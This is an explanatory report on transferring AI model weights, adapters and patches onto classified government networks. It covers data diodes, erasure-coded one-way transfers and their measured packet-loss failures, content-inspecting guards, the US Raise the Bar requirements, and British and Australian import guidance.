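# Moving AI model weights and patches onto classified networks: data diodes, cross-domain guards and proof that an old model is gone

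## Classified networks and the files that make up an AI model

Governments keep classified information on networks that have no open connection to the public internet. AI companies build and revise their models outside those networks, so someone has to copy a model onto a classified network before an intelligence analyst or military planner can use it on classified material. Every later version or repair has to be copied in the same way. Officials deliberately restrict this copying because they worry about what might come in with a file and what might leak out during the transfer. Much of the traffic they are used to consists of messages, documents and ordinary software, whereas a large AI model is hundreds of gigabytes of numbers that no person can read.

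Most public documents about these crossings come from the United States, with some of the plainest explanations coming from Australia and New Zealand.

### Security domains and the US levels

A network, or a group of networks under common rules, forms a security domain. For classified US systems, the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets their security rules, defines it as a domain that implements a security policy under a single administering authority. This definition appears in the *security domain* glossary entry of NIST, the US standards institute. Under the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *security domain* entry, the policy must cover classification, special handling rules and "releasability", meaning who outside the organisation may see the material. A domain is therefore not quite the same as a classification level, since two networks can both hold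 Secret material and still be separate domains if allied officers may use only one of them.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) calls the more sensitive of two connected domains the high side and the less sensitive one the low side. The terms are relative, so a Secret network is the high side to an unclassified network but the low side to a Top Secret one. Bringing an AI model onto a classified network from a less sensitive one is a low-to-high transfer.

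For cloud computing, the US Department of Defense sorts information into Impact Levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, lists four levels (2, 4, 5 and 6) in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Impact Level 5 covers unclassified information that needs extra protection, including data in unclassified national security systems. Impact Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

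According to DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the companion guide for companies that run the clouds, military users reach an Impact Level 5 service over NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, which has controlled access points to the internet. They reach an Impact Level 6 service only through private connections to SIPRNet, the Secret network, or through specially approved circuits. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* page describes such a cloud as a closed environment whose processing, storage and management functions connect only to SIPRNet. The management restriction matters a good deal to an AI company because the consoles engineers use to restart a server or read its logs are also inside the closed environment. At Microsoft, the people who operate them are cleared US citizens.

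DISA expects a provider's Secret cloud to be an exact or close copy of its commercial one. That should make it easier to run a commercial model there, but the model still has to be transferred to the Secret cloud.

The Impact Levels stop at Secret. Above that, the intelligence agencies offer their own approved cloud services, and the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for networks that carry the most sensitive intelligence. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is accredited to run government workloads from unclassified up to Top Secret, so a single company may own the machines on both sides of every boundary, but the boundaries remain. A model bound for a Top Secret network may have to cross twice, and the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) advises system owners to consider using one product between unclassified and Secret and a different one between Secret and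 Top Secret. A flaw in one product would then not open the whole route.

### Cross-domain solutions and the two dangers

The general name for the equipment and procedures at such a boundary is a cross-domain solution. The Committee on National Security Systems defines it as "a form of controlled interface" for accessing information in another security domain and transferring it between domains, manually or automatically. NIST's *cross domain solution* entry reproduces this wording. A cross-domain solution may consist of one device or several. The committee defines a controlled interface as a boundary with mechanisms that enforce the security policies of the connected systems and control the flow of information between them.

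The definition puts access and transfer side by side, but they are separate functions and usually separate products. An access solution lets a person at one device see and operate systems in several domains while no data passes from one domain to another. This is of little help with AI. An analyst with such a terminal could have an unclassified chatbot open in one window and a Secret report in the next, and could not paste the report into the chatbot, because that would move Secret text to the low side. For the model to work on the report, the model has to go to where the report is. That takes a transfer solution, which enforces security policy on data as it moves between domains, in one direction or both. (A multi-level solution, which holds material of several classifications in one system and relies on trusted labels to decide who may see what, also exists and has little bearing on imports.)

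*Cross-Domain Solutions with AWS* (AWS, 2024) describes two kinds of transfer equipment. One-way devices, or data diodes, physically limit data to a single direction. Guards inspect the data and block anything suspect or unfamiliar.

Importing a file to the high side requires these precautions because it carries two risks. The first is malicious content. An attacker, or a careless employee, with access to the low side could send up something that corrupts or disables systems on the high side. Secrets can also leak out, because an ordinary file transfer sends data in both directions. The receiving computer keeps sending back short acknowledgements so that the sender knows which pieces to send again, and those acknowledgements travel from high to low. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists an attack that combines the two risks, in which malicious software goes up to the high side and then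 uses the return path to send secrets down.

Equipment that inspects return traffic containing complex data can shrink a hidden channel but is unlikely to eliminate it, because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside other, valid data, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out. New Zealand's rules reflect the same concern. The country's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires any two-way gateway between a Secret network and a less classified one to have separate upward and downward paths, each with its own diode and physical infrastructure. The requirement appears in the *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* chapter of the national security manual.

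The Department of Defense also treats each flow separately. Before a crossing is approved, the information's owner must specify the flow's direction, data types, structure, transfer protocol and required throughput. Permission to send documents up therefore doesn't cover sending a model up, and neither permission covers bringing anything back down. The policy also defines a "reliable human review", for high-to-low transfers only, in which a person who knows the subject checks the material before it crosses.

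### What a model release contains

An AI model arrives at the boundary of a classified network as a bundle of files that differ widely in size and in how thoroughly anyone can inspect them.

Most of a model's data is its weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its behaviour. A model with one trillion of these numbers, or parameters, would fill 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, a common format in training. Developers often round the numbers more coarsely before putting a model into service, to save memory. At an average of 4.8 bits each, the same trillion parameters would fill 600 GB. This report uses a 600 GB weights file of this kind as its running example. Developers usually split such a file into dozens of pieces of several gigabytes each to make it easier to handle.

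*DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes the "sneaker-net" processes, such as burning CDs by hand, that until recently carried software to the Secret side. A cloud transfer service between Impact Levels 5 and 6 was about to spare the agency's software developers this work. At 700 MB a disc, the example file would need about 860 CDs.

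The rest of the release is small by comparison. The sizes below are rough and vary a lot between developers.

| Part | What it does | Rough size | What an update involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's behaviour | 600 GB in the example | Replacing the whole model |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Turn text into number codes; describe the model's layers and settings | Megabytes | Swapping small data files, which must match the weights |
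| Serving software | Loads the weights onto processors and answers requests | Gigabytes | An ordinary software patch |
| Adapter | Adjusts the behaviour of existing weights | Megabytes to several gigabytes | Adding or swapping a small file of numbers |
| Safety classifiers | Screen requests and answers for forbidden content | Megabytes to tens of gigabytes | Replacing a small, separate model |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions in plain language | Kilobytes | Editing text |

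Existing procedures fit serving software best, because it has the same kinds of security holes as other code and reviewers have decades of practice with code. A system prompt is even easier, since a reviewer can read it.

A large model consists mostly of big grids of numbers, called matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. Instead of retraining it, a developer can train an adapter made of two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, whose product has the same shape as the original. The serving software adds that product to the original matrix. The two thin matrices together hold about 262,000 numbers, 256 times fewer than the matrix they modify. At that ratio, an adapter that changed every part of the example model would hold about 4 billion numbers and take up roughly 8 GB at 16 bits each. Most adapters change only some of the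 matrices and are smaller.

An adapter is thus about the size of a software patch, but a reviewer who opens it finds only numbers. Much the same is true of a safety classifier. An adapter also works properly only on top of the exact weights it was trained for, so it is useless at a site with a different version of the model.

New weights are hard to deliver because further full training can change numbers anywhere in the file. A developer could in principle send just the differences, but it is simpler to ship all 600 GB again. The difficulty of a repair therefore depends on the form the developer gives it. If users discover a phrasing that gets the model to ignore its restrictions, the developer might add a sentence to the system prompt, send a new classifier of a few gigabytes, or retrain the model. Retraining may be the most thorough of these remedies, but it requires by far the largest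 transfer. It also leaves two complete models on the high side until someone deletes the old one.

### The parties in the chain

The supply chain starts with the developer, the company that trained the model and is usually the first to learn that a version has a defect. The next link is a cloud provider, which runs the machines on the high side, or an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a larger product for the government. This part of the chain can include several companies. DISA gives the example of one company's software running on a second company's cloud inside a third company's data centre, and applies its requirements to all three. The company that holds the government contract is ultimately responsible for compliance, including that of its suppliers. A developer that supplies its model through another company's product may well have no contract with the final user.

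More than one office handles the security review. DISA assesses a commercial cloud service and, if satisfied, grants it a provisional authorization. An official on the user's side must then accept the risk of the particular use by issuing an authority to operate. DISA's assessment doesn't cover the software needed to operate or configure the cloud, so that software goes through the normal approval process. The crossing itself also needs a decision from the department's risk committee or a working group acting on the committee's behalf.

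The equipment also has to meet the National Security Agency's security requirements. According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page, that office writes the requirements for cross-domain solutions across the US government and oversees their testing. It keeps its design and filtering standards on Intelink, the government's internal information-sharing service, so outsiders can find out who approves a crossing more easily than what the approved equipment checks.

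The government user at the far end of the chain is what DISA calls the mission owner, typically a program manager in one of the armed services or defence agencies who chooses the cloud service and is responsible for what runs on it. DISA wants mission owners to have sole control of the encryption keys for their stored data, partly so that they can make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, without the cloud provider's involvement. A developer further down the chain need not be involved either.

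The developer therefore knows why a version should be removed, but the mission owner or its contractor has the power to remove it. Some developers may have cleared staff on the high side; AWS now sells its Secret cloud to cleared companies as well as to agencies. But those employees cannot simply report what they see there to colleagues on the low side.

This arrangement raises two questions. The first is whether updates as large as the 600 GB example can get through the controls in reasonable time, given how often AI companies now produce them. The second is whether a developer can ever learn that the old version is gone. The removal of Anthropic's Claude from Pentagon systems brought that second question into a US court in 2026.

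## One-way links: how a data diode delivers a file without acknowledgement

A data diode carries data only upward, so secrets can't leak down through it even if an attacker controls every computer on the high side. This also makes large files awkward to deliver, because the sender can't find out whether a file arrived and the receiver can't request missing parts.

### The hardware

Fibre-optic network equipment commonly uses two fibres, one for each direction. Each device has a transmit port with a light source and a receive port with a light sensor. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, describes a diode with a fibre from the low side's transmitter to the high side's receiver and none running back. An inspector can confirm the link's direction by looking at the cabling. A firewall offers no comparable assurance,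 because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software may be able to rewrite its rules.

Ordinary network equipment needs a workaround to run over a one-way link. Stevens's low-side transceiver would not run unless it detected light from a partner, so the design included a third transceiver to supply that light. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode that instead uses a splitter to send some of the low side's own light back to its receive port. The rest of the diode was two media converters, small boxes that join copper network cable to fibre, with electrical tape over the high side's transmit port. The parts cost about $70, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

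BAE Systems' *Data Diode*, a 2018 datasheet, describes a commercial diode with one fibre in and one fibre out, whose electronics repeat the signal only from input to output. The diode came in models for 100 megabits, 1 gigabit and 10 gigabits a second. Only the two slower models had a Common Criteria certificate at the top assurance level and a place on the US baseline of cross-domain products.

In France, the diode is the only compulsory part of a direct low-to-high connection. *Recommandations pour les architectures des interconnexions multiniveaux* (2024), a guide from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the one-way device needs the agency's approval at the high side's classification level. It recommends putting the diode ahead of the machines that check signatures and scan for malicious code, so that an attacker who takes over one of those machines has no two-way channel for controlling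 it. The drawback is that the sender can't see when a file fails a check, because the checks run on the high side.

### Breaking the connection in two

An ordinary file transfer relies on TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, for acknowledgements. Even to open a TCP connection, the sender must send a request, receive a reply and confirm it. A diode blocks that reply, so the transfer stops before any of the file is sent. Computers on a local network also normally need a reply to discover each other's hardware addresses, so Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's address by hand for some programs.

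A diode therefore needs a computer with special software on each side. Vendors call this arrangement a protocol break, and Owl Computing Technologies' *All Data Diodes Are Not Equal* uses the term for the separation between the two networks' normal connections. The French agency ANSSI publishes open-source software of this kind called lidi, and its *Command line parameters* page explains the parts. An application on the low side opens a normal TCP connection to lidi's sending program. That program cuts the data into blocks, cuts the blocks into packets, adds spare packets and transmits everything over UDP, a simpler protocol without acknowledgements. On the high side, lidi's receiving program rebuilds the blocks and sends them to their destination over a second TCP connection.

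The low-side application still receives acknowledgements, but they come from the sending program, also on the low side, and confirm only that this program has the data. A copying tool can therefore report success when nothing has reached the high side. The sending program has no way to detect this, or even to check whether a receiver is switched on. Lidi sends a heartbeat message through the diode every five seconds, and the receiver displays a warning if ten seconds pass without one. The warning helps high-side operators notice a dead link, but it can't be sent back to the low side.

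In Stevens's prototype for email and files, the low side sent a small packet before each item giving its type, length, origin, destination and serial number, and another after it to mark the end. The end marker can be lost or arrive before the last of the data. Story and den Besten's simplest test program instead treated 200 milliseconds of silence as the end of a file. They had first tried 100 milliseconds, but some transfers on Apple computers ended too early.

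### Spare packets

Packets can be lost even on a short cable between two working machines. The crudest protection is to send everything more than once. Sending the 600 GB example file twice means transmitting 1.2 TB. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends everything twice by default. It sends packets in groups of 100 and repeats each group, so up to 100 consecutive packets can be lost without any data going missing from the file.

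An erasure code gives more protection for less traffic. Suppose the sender has two numbers to deliver. It can treat them as the heights of two points on a graph, draw a straight line through them, and send the heights of two more points on that line as spares. Any two of the four points determine the line, so the receiver can lose any two and still recover the original numbers. The same principle works for a thousand packets, though the curve is more complicated. In an ideal code, any thousand of the packets sent are enough to rebuild the originals.

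UDPcast, an older open-source program, uses a code of roughly this kind. Lidi uses RaptorQ, a fountain code. A fountain code makes each spare packet by combining a selection of the originals, and the receiver recovers missing packets by solving the resulting equations. The sender can produce any number of spares. RaptorQ occasionally needs a packet or two more than the ideal, which is negligible here.

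Network equipment that accepts large packets can carry about 8,900 bytes of data in each, so the 600 GB example file fills about 67 million packets. If the link loses one packet in a million at random, it will lose about 67 of them. The chance that it loses none is below one in 10²⁹, so a transfer without any repair will fail.

Now suppose the sender groups the packets into blocks of 1,000 and adds ten spares to each. A block fails only if at least 11 of its 1,010 packets go missing. The average number missing is 0.00101, and the probability of 11 or more is approximately

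0.00101¹¹ / 11! ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴¹.

The file has about 67,000 blocks, and the chance that any of them fails is about 2 in 10³⁶. The spares add only 6 GB. Even if the link lost one packet in every thousand, the file would still get through more than 99.9% of the time.

### Why bursts break the calculation

All of this assumes that packets are lost independently. In practice they tend to be lost together, mostly after they have crossed the diode.

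The receiving computer holds arriving packets in a buffer, a reserved area of memory, until the receiving program collects them. When the buffer is full, the computer discards any further packets. Story and den Besten used a minimal program to send test files between two Linux computers 400,000 times, and compared the packets sent with the packets received. Buffer overflow accounted for 99.99% of the losses.

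A brief pause in the receiving program can cause a burst of losses. At 1 gigabit a second, about 14 packets of the example's size arrive every millisecond, and the standard Linux buffer of 213 kilobytes holds at most 24 of them. If the program stops for three milliseconds, perhaps because it is waiting for a disk, 42 packets arrive and at least 18 are lost. Because these packets are sent close together, they almost certainly belong to the same block, which has only ten spares. One such pause in the whole transfer would ruin the file, even though the loss rate would be only about one in 3.7 million, well below the one in a million assumed above.

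Lidi's default settings come close to the worked example. They give each block of about 500 packets roughly ten spares. Story and den Besten found that the buffer overflowed in 79 of 10,000 trials of 1 gigabit each, and 71 of those 79 transfers failed. The failed transfers had typically lost 57 packets, compared with two or three for the eight that succeeded. With spares equal to half the original data, the buffer overflowed in 93 trials, again with typical losses of about 50 packets, but every transfer succeeded.

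The table gives some of their other results on Linux, each from 10,000 trials of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes).

| Program | Protection | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat, a basic networking tool | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s, about half of it waiting to be sure the data had ended |
| UDPcast, limited to 750 megabits a second | None | 76.99% | 1.90 s |
| UDPcast, same limit | 32 spares per 128 packets | 100% | 3.98 s |
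| lidi | 2% spare data (default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% spare data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, no speed limit | Everything sent once | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, no speed limit | Everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

A model is much less likely to arrive intact than these percentages suggest, because the example file is 4,800 times the size of a test file. At lidi's default success rate, the chance of 4,800 successes in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Even a configuration with a perfect score may not be reliable enough. Ten thousand trials total 1.25 terabytes, or about two copies of the example file, so a configuration that fails three times in 10,000 could still have passed them all. At that rate, the full 600 GB would arrive intact only about a quarter of the time. The tests also used small desktop computers and left the operating system's buffer limits for these programs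 unchanged, so a well-tuned server ought to do better. Story and den Besten note that makers of commercial diodes don't publish reliability figures, so it is hard to say how much better those diodes do.

Operators can deal with bursts of lost packets at both the sending and receiving ends. The sender can put the spares further from the packets they protect. If it takes one packet from each of 100 blocks in turn, 18 consecutive losses remove only one packet from each of 18 blocks, which ten spares per block easily cover. The receiver then has to hold 100 unfinished blocks, about 900 megabytes, in memory. Very large blocks have much the same effect. cea-sec's *Hairgap*, a French tool that its developers have since archived, came with advice to use large blocks and 50% redundant data for very reliable transfers.

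A bigger buffer is the obvious remedy on the receiving side. ANSSI's *Tweaking parameters* page recommends about 97.5 megabytes for lidi, over 400 times the Linux default. Story and den Besten also found that larger buffers helped a great deal, but *Packet loss (almost) explained*, a set of notes from an open-source diode project, says they help only with short bursts and are no use when sending several gigabytes. Both can be right, because a buffer covers a pause but can't make up for a receiver that is too slow on average. If data arrives at 125 megabytes a second and the disk writes 120, lidi's recommended buffer fills in about 20 seconds, but the example file takes 80 minutes to send.

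The sender has to slow down for a slow receiver, and Stevens's program had an adjustable delay between packets for this purpose. Slowing down can also make transfers less reliable, though. When Story and den Besten's test program used a single thread (one sequence of instructions) both to collect packets and to write them out, only 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits a second, against 99.6% at full speed. When writing had its own thread, all the transfers at 500 megabits a second succeeded. Story and den Besten advise developers to reduce losses before working on repairing them, since the decoding needed for repair can itself make a receiver too slow.

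Eight of the 400,000 Linux trials still lost packets, between one and 109 each, and nobody has explained why. At that rate, about one in ten 600 GB transfers would have such a loss.

Settings can also interact badly. crabedefrance's *Performance and fiability parameters*, part of the documentation for an independent variant of lidi, recommends raising the packet size from 1,500 to 9,000 bytes where the network allows it. The variant's default repair setting is 6,000 bytes per block, and according to the same page, the program generates no repair data if this setting is smaller than one packet. An operator who raises the packet size to 9,000 bytes without changing the repair setting will therefore have no repair data.

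### Files that disappear without an error

According to crabedefrance's *Session* page, when the lidi variant can't rebuild a block, it discards everything that follows until the sender opens a new connection. If the sender sends all 600 GB over one connection and a block fails early on, nearly the whole transfer is lost. Developers usually split the weights into pieces anyway, and opening a new connection for each piece limits the loss.

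The operator may not see an error message either. In Story and den Besten's tests, lidi's receiving program never exited after a failed transfer, so they stopped it after 60 seconds. UDPcast's receiver once ran for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet.

Other failures happen after the diode software has rebuilt a file correctly. *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)*, a set-up guide from the security vendor OPSWAT, describes them with unusual candor. In OPSWAT's system, approved files go into a shared folder on the low side. The diode copies each file to a folder on the high side and deletes the original. Scanning software on the high side then picks up the copy and passes it on.

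If the high-side destination can't keep up, the diode stores the waiting files on its disk. Once the disk is full, the diode silently drops new files because it has no way to signal the sender to slow down. On the low side, a lost file can look the same as a delivered one. If the machine fails and a standby takes over, the files waiting on the failed machine's disk are also lost, and someone has to resend them by hand. OPSWAT advises leaving plenty of spare capacity, limiting the size of each file and splitting very large files before they cross.

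The scanning software can also open a file that the diode is still writing, and scan or forward only part of it. OPSWAT's fix is to have the software ignore any file that has changed within a set time. It suggests 30 seconds for typical files, or longer than the largest file takes to cross if partial scans occur. OPSWAT gives a file-transfer speed of 500 megabits a second for its gigabit licence. At that speed, an 8 GB piece of a model takes a little over two minutes to cross. If the developer sent the weights as a single file, the wait would have to be more than two hours and 40 minutes.

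Splitting a model into many files can make the transfer fail on older equipment. OPSWAT reports that with one outdated version of the file-sharing software, transfers stop after the first 10 to 15 files, so a model in 75 pieces would not get across.

### Finding a bad copy and getting a new one

The high side can detect bad or missing pieces by checking what it received against a manifest. Before sending, the low side computes a hash of each piece and lists the hashes in the manifest, together with the file names and sizes. For 75 pieces of 8 GB each, the SHA-256 hashes take up only 2,400 bytes, so the low side can send the manifest through the diode many times. The high side computes the hashes again from the files it received and compares them with those in the manifest. If the software picked up a piece too early, its hash won't match, and if a piece never arrived, the manifest will list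 a file that the high side doesn't have.

Pydiode does a simpler version of this automatically, sending a hash of the whole stream in its final packets. The finished file is worth checking even with an erasure code, because decoding can succeed and still produce the wrong data. According to the documentation for the lidi variant, if an operator turns off the network's own error checks, the decoder can pass on corrupted blocks undetected. A matching hash shows that the copy agrees with the manifest, but not that the model is safe to run.

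If a manifest goes missing along with its files, the high side may not know that anyone sent anything. Stevens suggested sending a summary of recent transfers at regular intervals, so that a missing summary would be a warning. The high side can also detect a loss from the serial numbers, because if item 42 arrives straight after item 40, item 41 is missing.

The sender cannot tell from any of this whether a file arrived. In Stevens's design, a program on the high side searched the log for missing or damaged items and listed their serial numbers. The low side kept details of what it had sent, and possibly the contents, until someone confirmed delivery. Given the list, a second program on the low side resent those items. Stevens built the system around whole files and messages because a person might have to report the failures, and reporting a missing file is more efficient than reporting thousands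 of missing packets. OPSWAT's method 27 years later is much the same, with someone comparing an inventory of the source with one of the destination. ANSSI has also built *eurydice*, a more user-friendly file-transfer system, on top of lidi, and its page lists file history and data retention among its features.

The sender could send everything again without waiting for a report. If each of the 75 pieces had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, one pass would deliver the full set 47% of the time and two passes 99% of the time. But a full disk on the high side would make both passes fail, and the sender would not know unless someone with access to the high side reported it. Even a message as short as "send piece 12 again" is information leaving a classified network, so whoever passes it on needs permission.

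## Guards: how content inspection decides what may cross

A data diode can carry a virus onto a classified network as readily as a model, so a guard has to check the contents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes one-way systems in which the diode typically has processing equipment around it, so some filters may check a file before it crosses the diode and others after.

### One document's route through a guard

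Suppose an AI company's release comes with an installation guide in Word that contains a network diagram and an embedded spreadsheet of settings. The sequence of checks a guard runs on such a file varies between products, but government guidance and vendors' descriptions agree on most of the steps.

The guard first confirms that the sender has permission to use this route, then identifies the file type. The ".docx" extension is weak evidence because the sender chose it, so a filter reads the contents. A Word document is a ZIP archive of smaller files and starts with the letters "PK", whereas a Windows program starts with "MZ". Spreadsheets and Android apps are ZIP archives too, so the filter must also look for the parts that only a Word document has.

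Next the guard breaks the document into simpler elements until standard filters can inspect each one, a process that Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* calls recursive decomposition. The document yields text, a JPEG image and a spreadsheet, which is another archive and has to be broken down in the same way. An attachment locked with a password would stop the process because the guard couldn't inspect its contents.

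Antivirus software then compares each part with known malicious code. Some systems also open files in a sealed test machine, called a detonation chamber, and watch how they behave. Both methods can miss new attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers making harmful content inert, where possible, more effective than trying to detect it.

Content disarm and reconstruction builds a new file from only the elements that the format's specification allows. The filter might drop any macros (small programs stored in a document), decode a JPEG into pixels and save them as a new image, which discards code hidden in unused parts of the original. The reader sees the same document, but its bytes and hash have changed, so it no longer matches the developer's manifest and digital signature. Someone has to compute a new hash after the rebuilding, and the high side then relies on the guard for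 assurance that nothing important changed. The Australian guidance asks operators to warn users when a guard will modify their data.

The guard checks the rebuilt parts against a schema, a precise description of what the data may contain. For the settings spreadsheet, the schema might require every network port to be a whole number from 0 to 65,535. An entry of 70,000 would fail, and so would a line of program code.

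Another filter searches for forbidden terms, called dirty words, such as code names and classification markings. It matters most for traffic leaving the classified network, but it can also check incoming traffic for Top Secret text that someone has misplaced on a lower network. A simple search would miss a misspelled word or a picture of the word. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that word filters alone won't stop someone who is deliberately leaking secrets.

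If the file passes these checks, the guard releases it or sends it to a person for approval. Logiq, a British contractor, says low-risk transfers may go through automatically, while unusual formats may need an independent review. Under an Australian rule for manual imports, reproduced in ismcontrol.pages.dev's *ISM-1778* (2022), a file that fails goes into quarantine until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it.

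The guard also logs its decisions and any change to its own configuration, but the sender may learn very little of this. Australian guidance tells operators not to send security-related feedback about failed transfers to the low side, because a system should not reveal information about itself or the high side. A developer whose file failed a check may then not know much more than one whose file was lost after crossing the diode.

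### Refusal by default

A guard blocks everything its rules don't explicitly allow, whereas ordinary antivirus software lets a file through unless it detects something bad. A guard therefore blocks even a harmless file if it has no filter for that file's format.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants guards to monitor the size, volume and type of incoming data, and to raise an alert or block data that comes from an unknown source or at an unusual time. A guard set up for documents would probably flag or block the first 600 GB delivery.

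A guard should also treat a breakdown as a refusal, because a filter that crashes hasn't approved the file. Under the US rule, as given on myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces NIST's security controls, a guard must confirm that every filter finished without errors and in the correct order. If the whole guard fails, the usual Australian advice is to block all data until the guard can work safely again. If users can't wait that long, the guard should send an urgent alert so that users can switch to another method while staff investigate.

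### The Raise the Bar programme

A guard has to open and interpret files that may be hostile, which makes it a target. A malicious picture might exploit a flaw in the guard's image filter to take control of the filter and make it approve the picture. The US addresses this risk with Raise the Bar, a set of requirements that Eclypsium, a security company, dates to 2018. According to the NSA, the programme is meant to cover every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information, as well as those sold for export.

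The detailed requirements are restricted, but one central principle, RAIN, is public. *Fragmented cross-domain solution*, a patent published on Justia, expands the acronym as "redundant, always invoked, independent implementations and non-bypassable".

NIST's controls call for redundant, independent filters: each data type needs more than one, and they must use different code and supporting libraries. myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms* gives the example of two JPEG filters built on different vendors' libraries. Suppose each filter misses one malicious image in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If they share a library, an image that exploits a flaw in it may get past both, and the second filter adds almost no protection. Real filters fall between these two cases, since two programmers can misread a vague specification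 in the same way.

NIST recommends a linear pipeline, in which each filter passes its output to the next, to make sure that filters always run. The operating system can enforce this by letting the second filter read only what the first has written. myctrl.tools' *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines* warns that running filters for one data type in parallel tends to create ways to bypass them. For example, a routing mistake could send a file down a branch that is missing a filter.

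*X-ARBITOR* (2021), a product sheet from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes a guard of this kind. The guard can control flows among up to 22 domains. Administrators set and digitally sign a filtering policy for each flow, and the guard uses cryptography to enforce the path through the filters. AFRL says that one of the programme's acceptable design patterns is based on this guard.

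A guard also has to pass laboratory tests. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), describes three main kinds. A full assessment covers every feature, including ones the customer doesn't plan to use. A delta assessment covers all changes since the last test, and a regression assessment covers fixes for problems found during either of the other two. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*, the process takes months and includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

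Products that pass can go on the NSA's list of approved equipment, also called the baseline. The list covers both transfer and access products, according to Bachicha (2022) in *Birds of a Feather*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation. A guard must be on the list before anyone can connect it to a Defense Department classified network, although networks for the most sensitive intelligence may use a different approval process. The site then tests the installed system, and the approval is up for renewal every year.

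The requirements also change. Adam says the NSA updates them annually, but the February 2024 briefing lists the 2021 release, version 4.1, dated 11 July 2022. No newer edition appears to have been named in public, though one may well exist on the NSA's restricted sites.

In January 2022 President Biden put pressure on agencies that still had older equipment. The White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022) gave the NSA 60 days to order every agency with a cross-domain solution connected to a national security system to report its progress towards compliance. Agencies also had to confirm that they had installed the latest patches and kept usable logs. For each installation they had to supply a plan with milestones and identify any funding shortfall that stood in the way. A separate clause gave them 90 days to create an inventory.

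The inventories can be classified as high as Top Secret, so outsiders can't tell how many guards now comply. The work was still under way in May 2026, when the Department of Defense sought a contractor to make the CENTAUR III system meet the NSA's standards (*Cross-Domain Cybersecurity Re-Baselining and Certification*, 2026).

### British and Australian advice on imports

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) long recommended a pattern for importing data safely. Glasswall, a vendor of file-cleaning software, summarises it as turning complex formats into simple ones that are easy to verify, and preventing active code from running at the destination. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) adds that hardware should check the structure of the simplified data, and that files embedded in other files need the same treatment.

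For example, software on the exposed side could convert the network diagram in the installation guide into a plain grid of pixels, preceded by its width and height. At three bytes per pixel, a grid of 1,000 by 800 pixels must be exactly 2.4 million bytes long. A simple circuit can check that length, and it doesn't need to check the colours because every value is a valid colour. An attacker might take over the conversion software, which has to process the original image, but the software could still send only pixels to the high side.

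The Australian advice also recommends converting files to standard formats, rebuilding them and checking the result against a schema. It places less weight on a hardware checker and more on overlapping layers of protection, including conventional antivirus scanning. In case an attacker takes over a filter, it recommends resetting between sessions the software that handles complex files, so that the attacker can't stay there.

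For new systems, Britain's NCSC replaced its 13 cross-domain security principles with six design principles in spring 2026. Each of the earlier principles described protection against a given type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) advises designers to consider the whole flow of data rather than rely on a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the result as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves.

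The NCSC is also retiring the old import pattern. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reported in May 2026 that template patterns for secure transfers were still to come, so a British team planning to import AI models at that point had new principles but no new template to follow.

### From fixed messages to compiled programs

How much assurance any of this gives depends on the data. For example, a military position report might have exactly 20 characters: a four-digit unit number, a four-digit time, a latitude and longitude to the nearest minute of arc, and one letter for the classification. A filter can check every character. The time must be between 0000 and 2359, the minutes can't exceed 59, and the classification must be one that the destination may hold.

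If only one classification letter is acceptable, the number of valid messages is

10,000 units × 1,440 times × 10,802 latitudes × 21,602 longitudes ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵.

There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible strings of 20 bytes, so almost all of them fail. An attacker who could choose freely among the valid messages could convey at most 52 bits, or about six bytes, in each one. That is too little for useful malware, and the receiving program would treat the bytes only as a position. The report could still be false, because a filter can confirm that a ship's reported position is on the globe but not that the ship is there.

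A compiled program is at the other extreme. A filter can confirm that the file has a proper header and that its sections are at the locations listed there. It can't establish in general what the program will do, because no procedure can answer that correctly for every program, a limit that follows from Alan Turing's work in 1936. Running the program in a detonation chamber shows what it does there, but it may behave differently on another date or another network.

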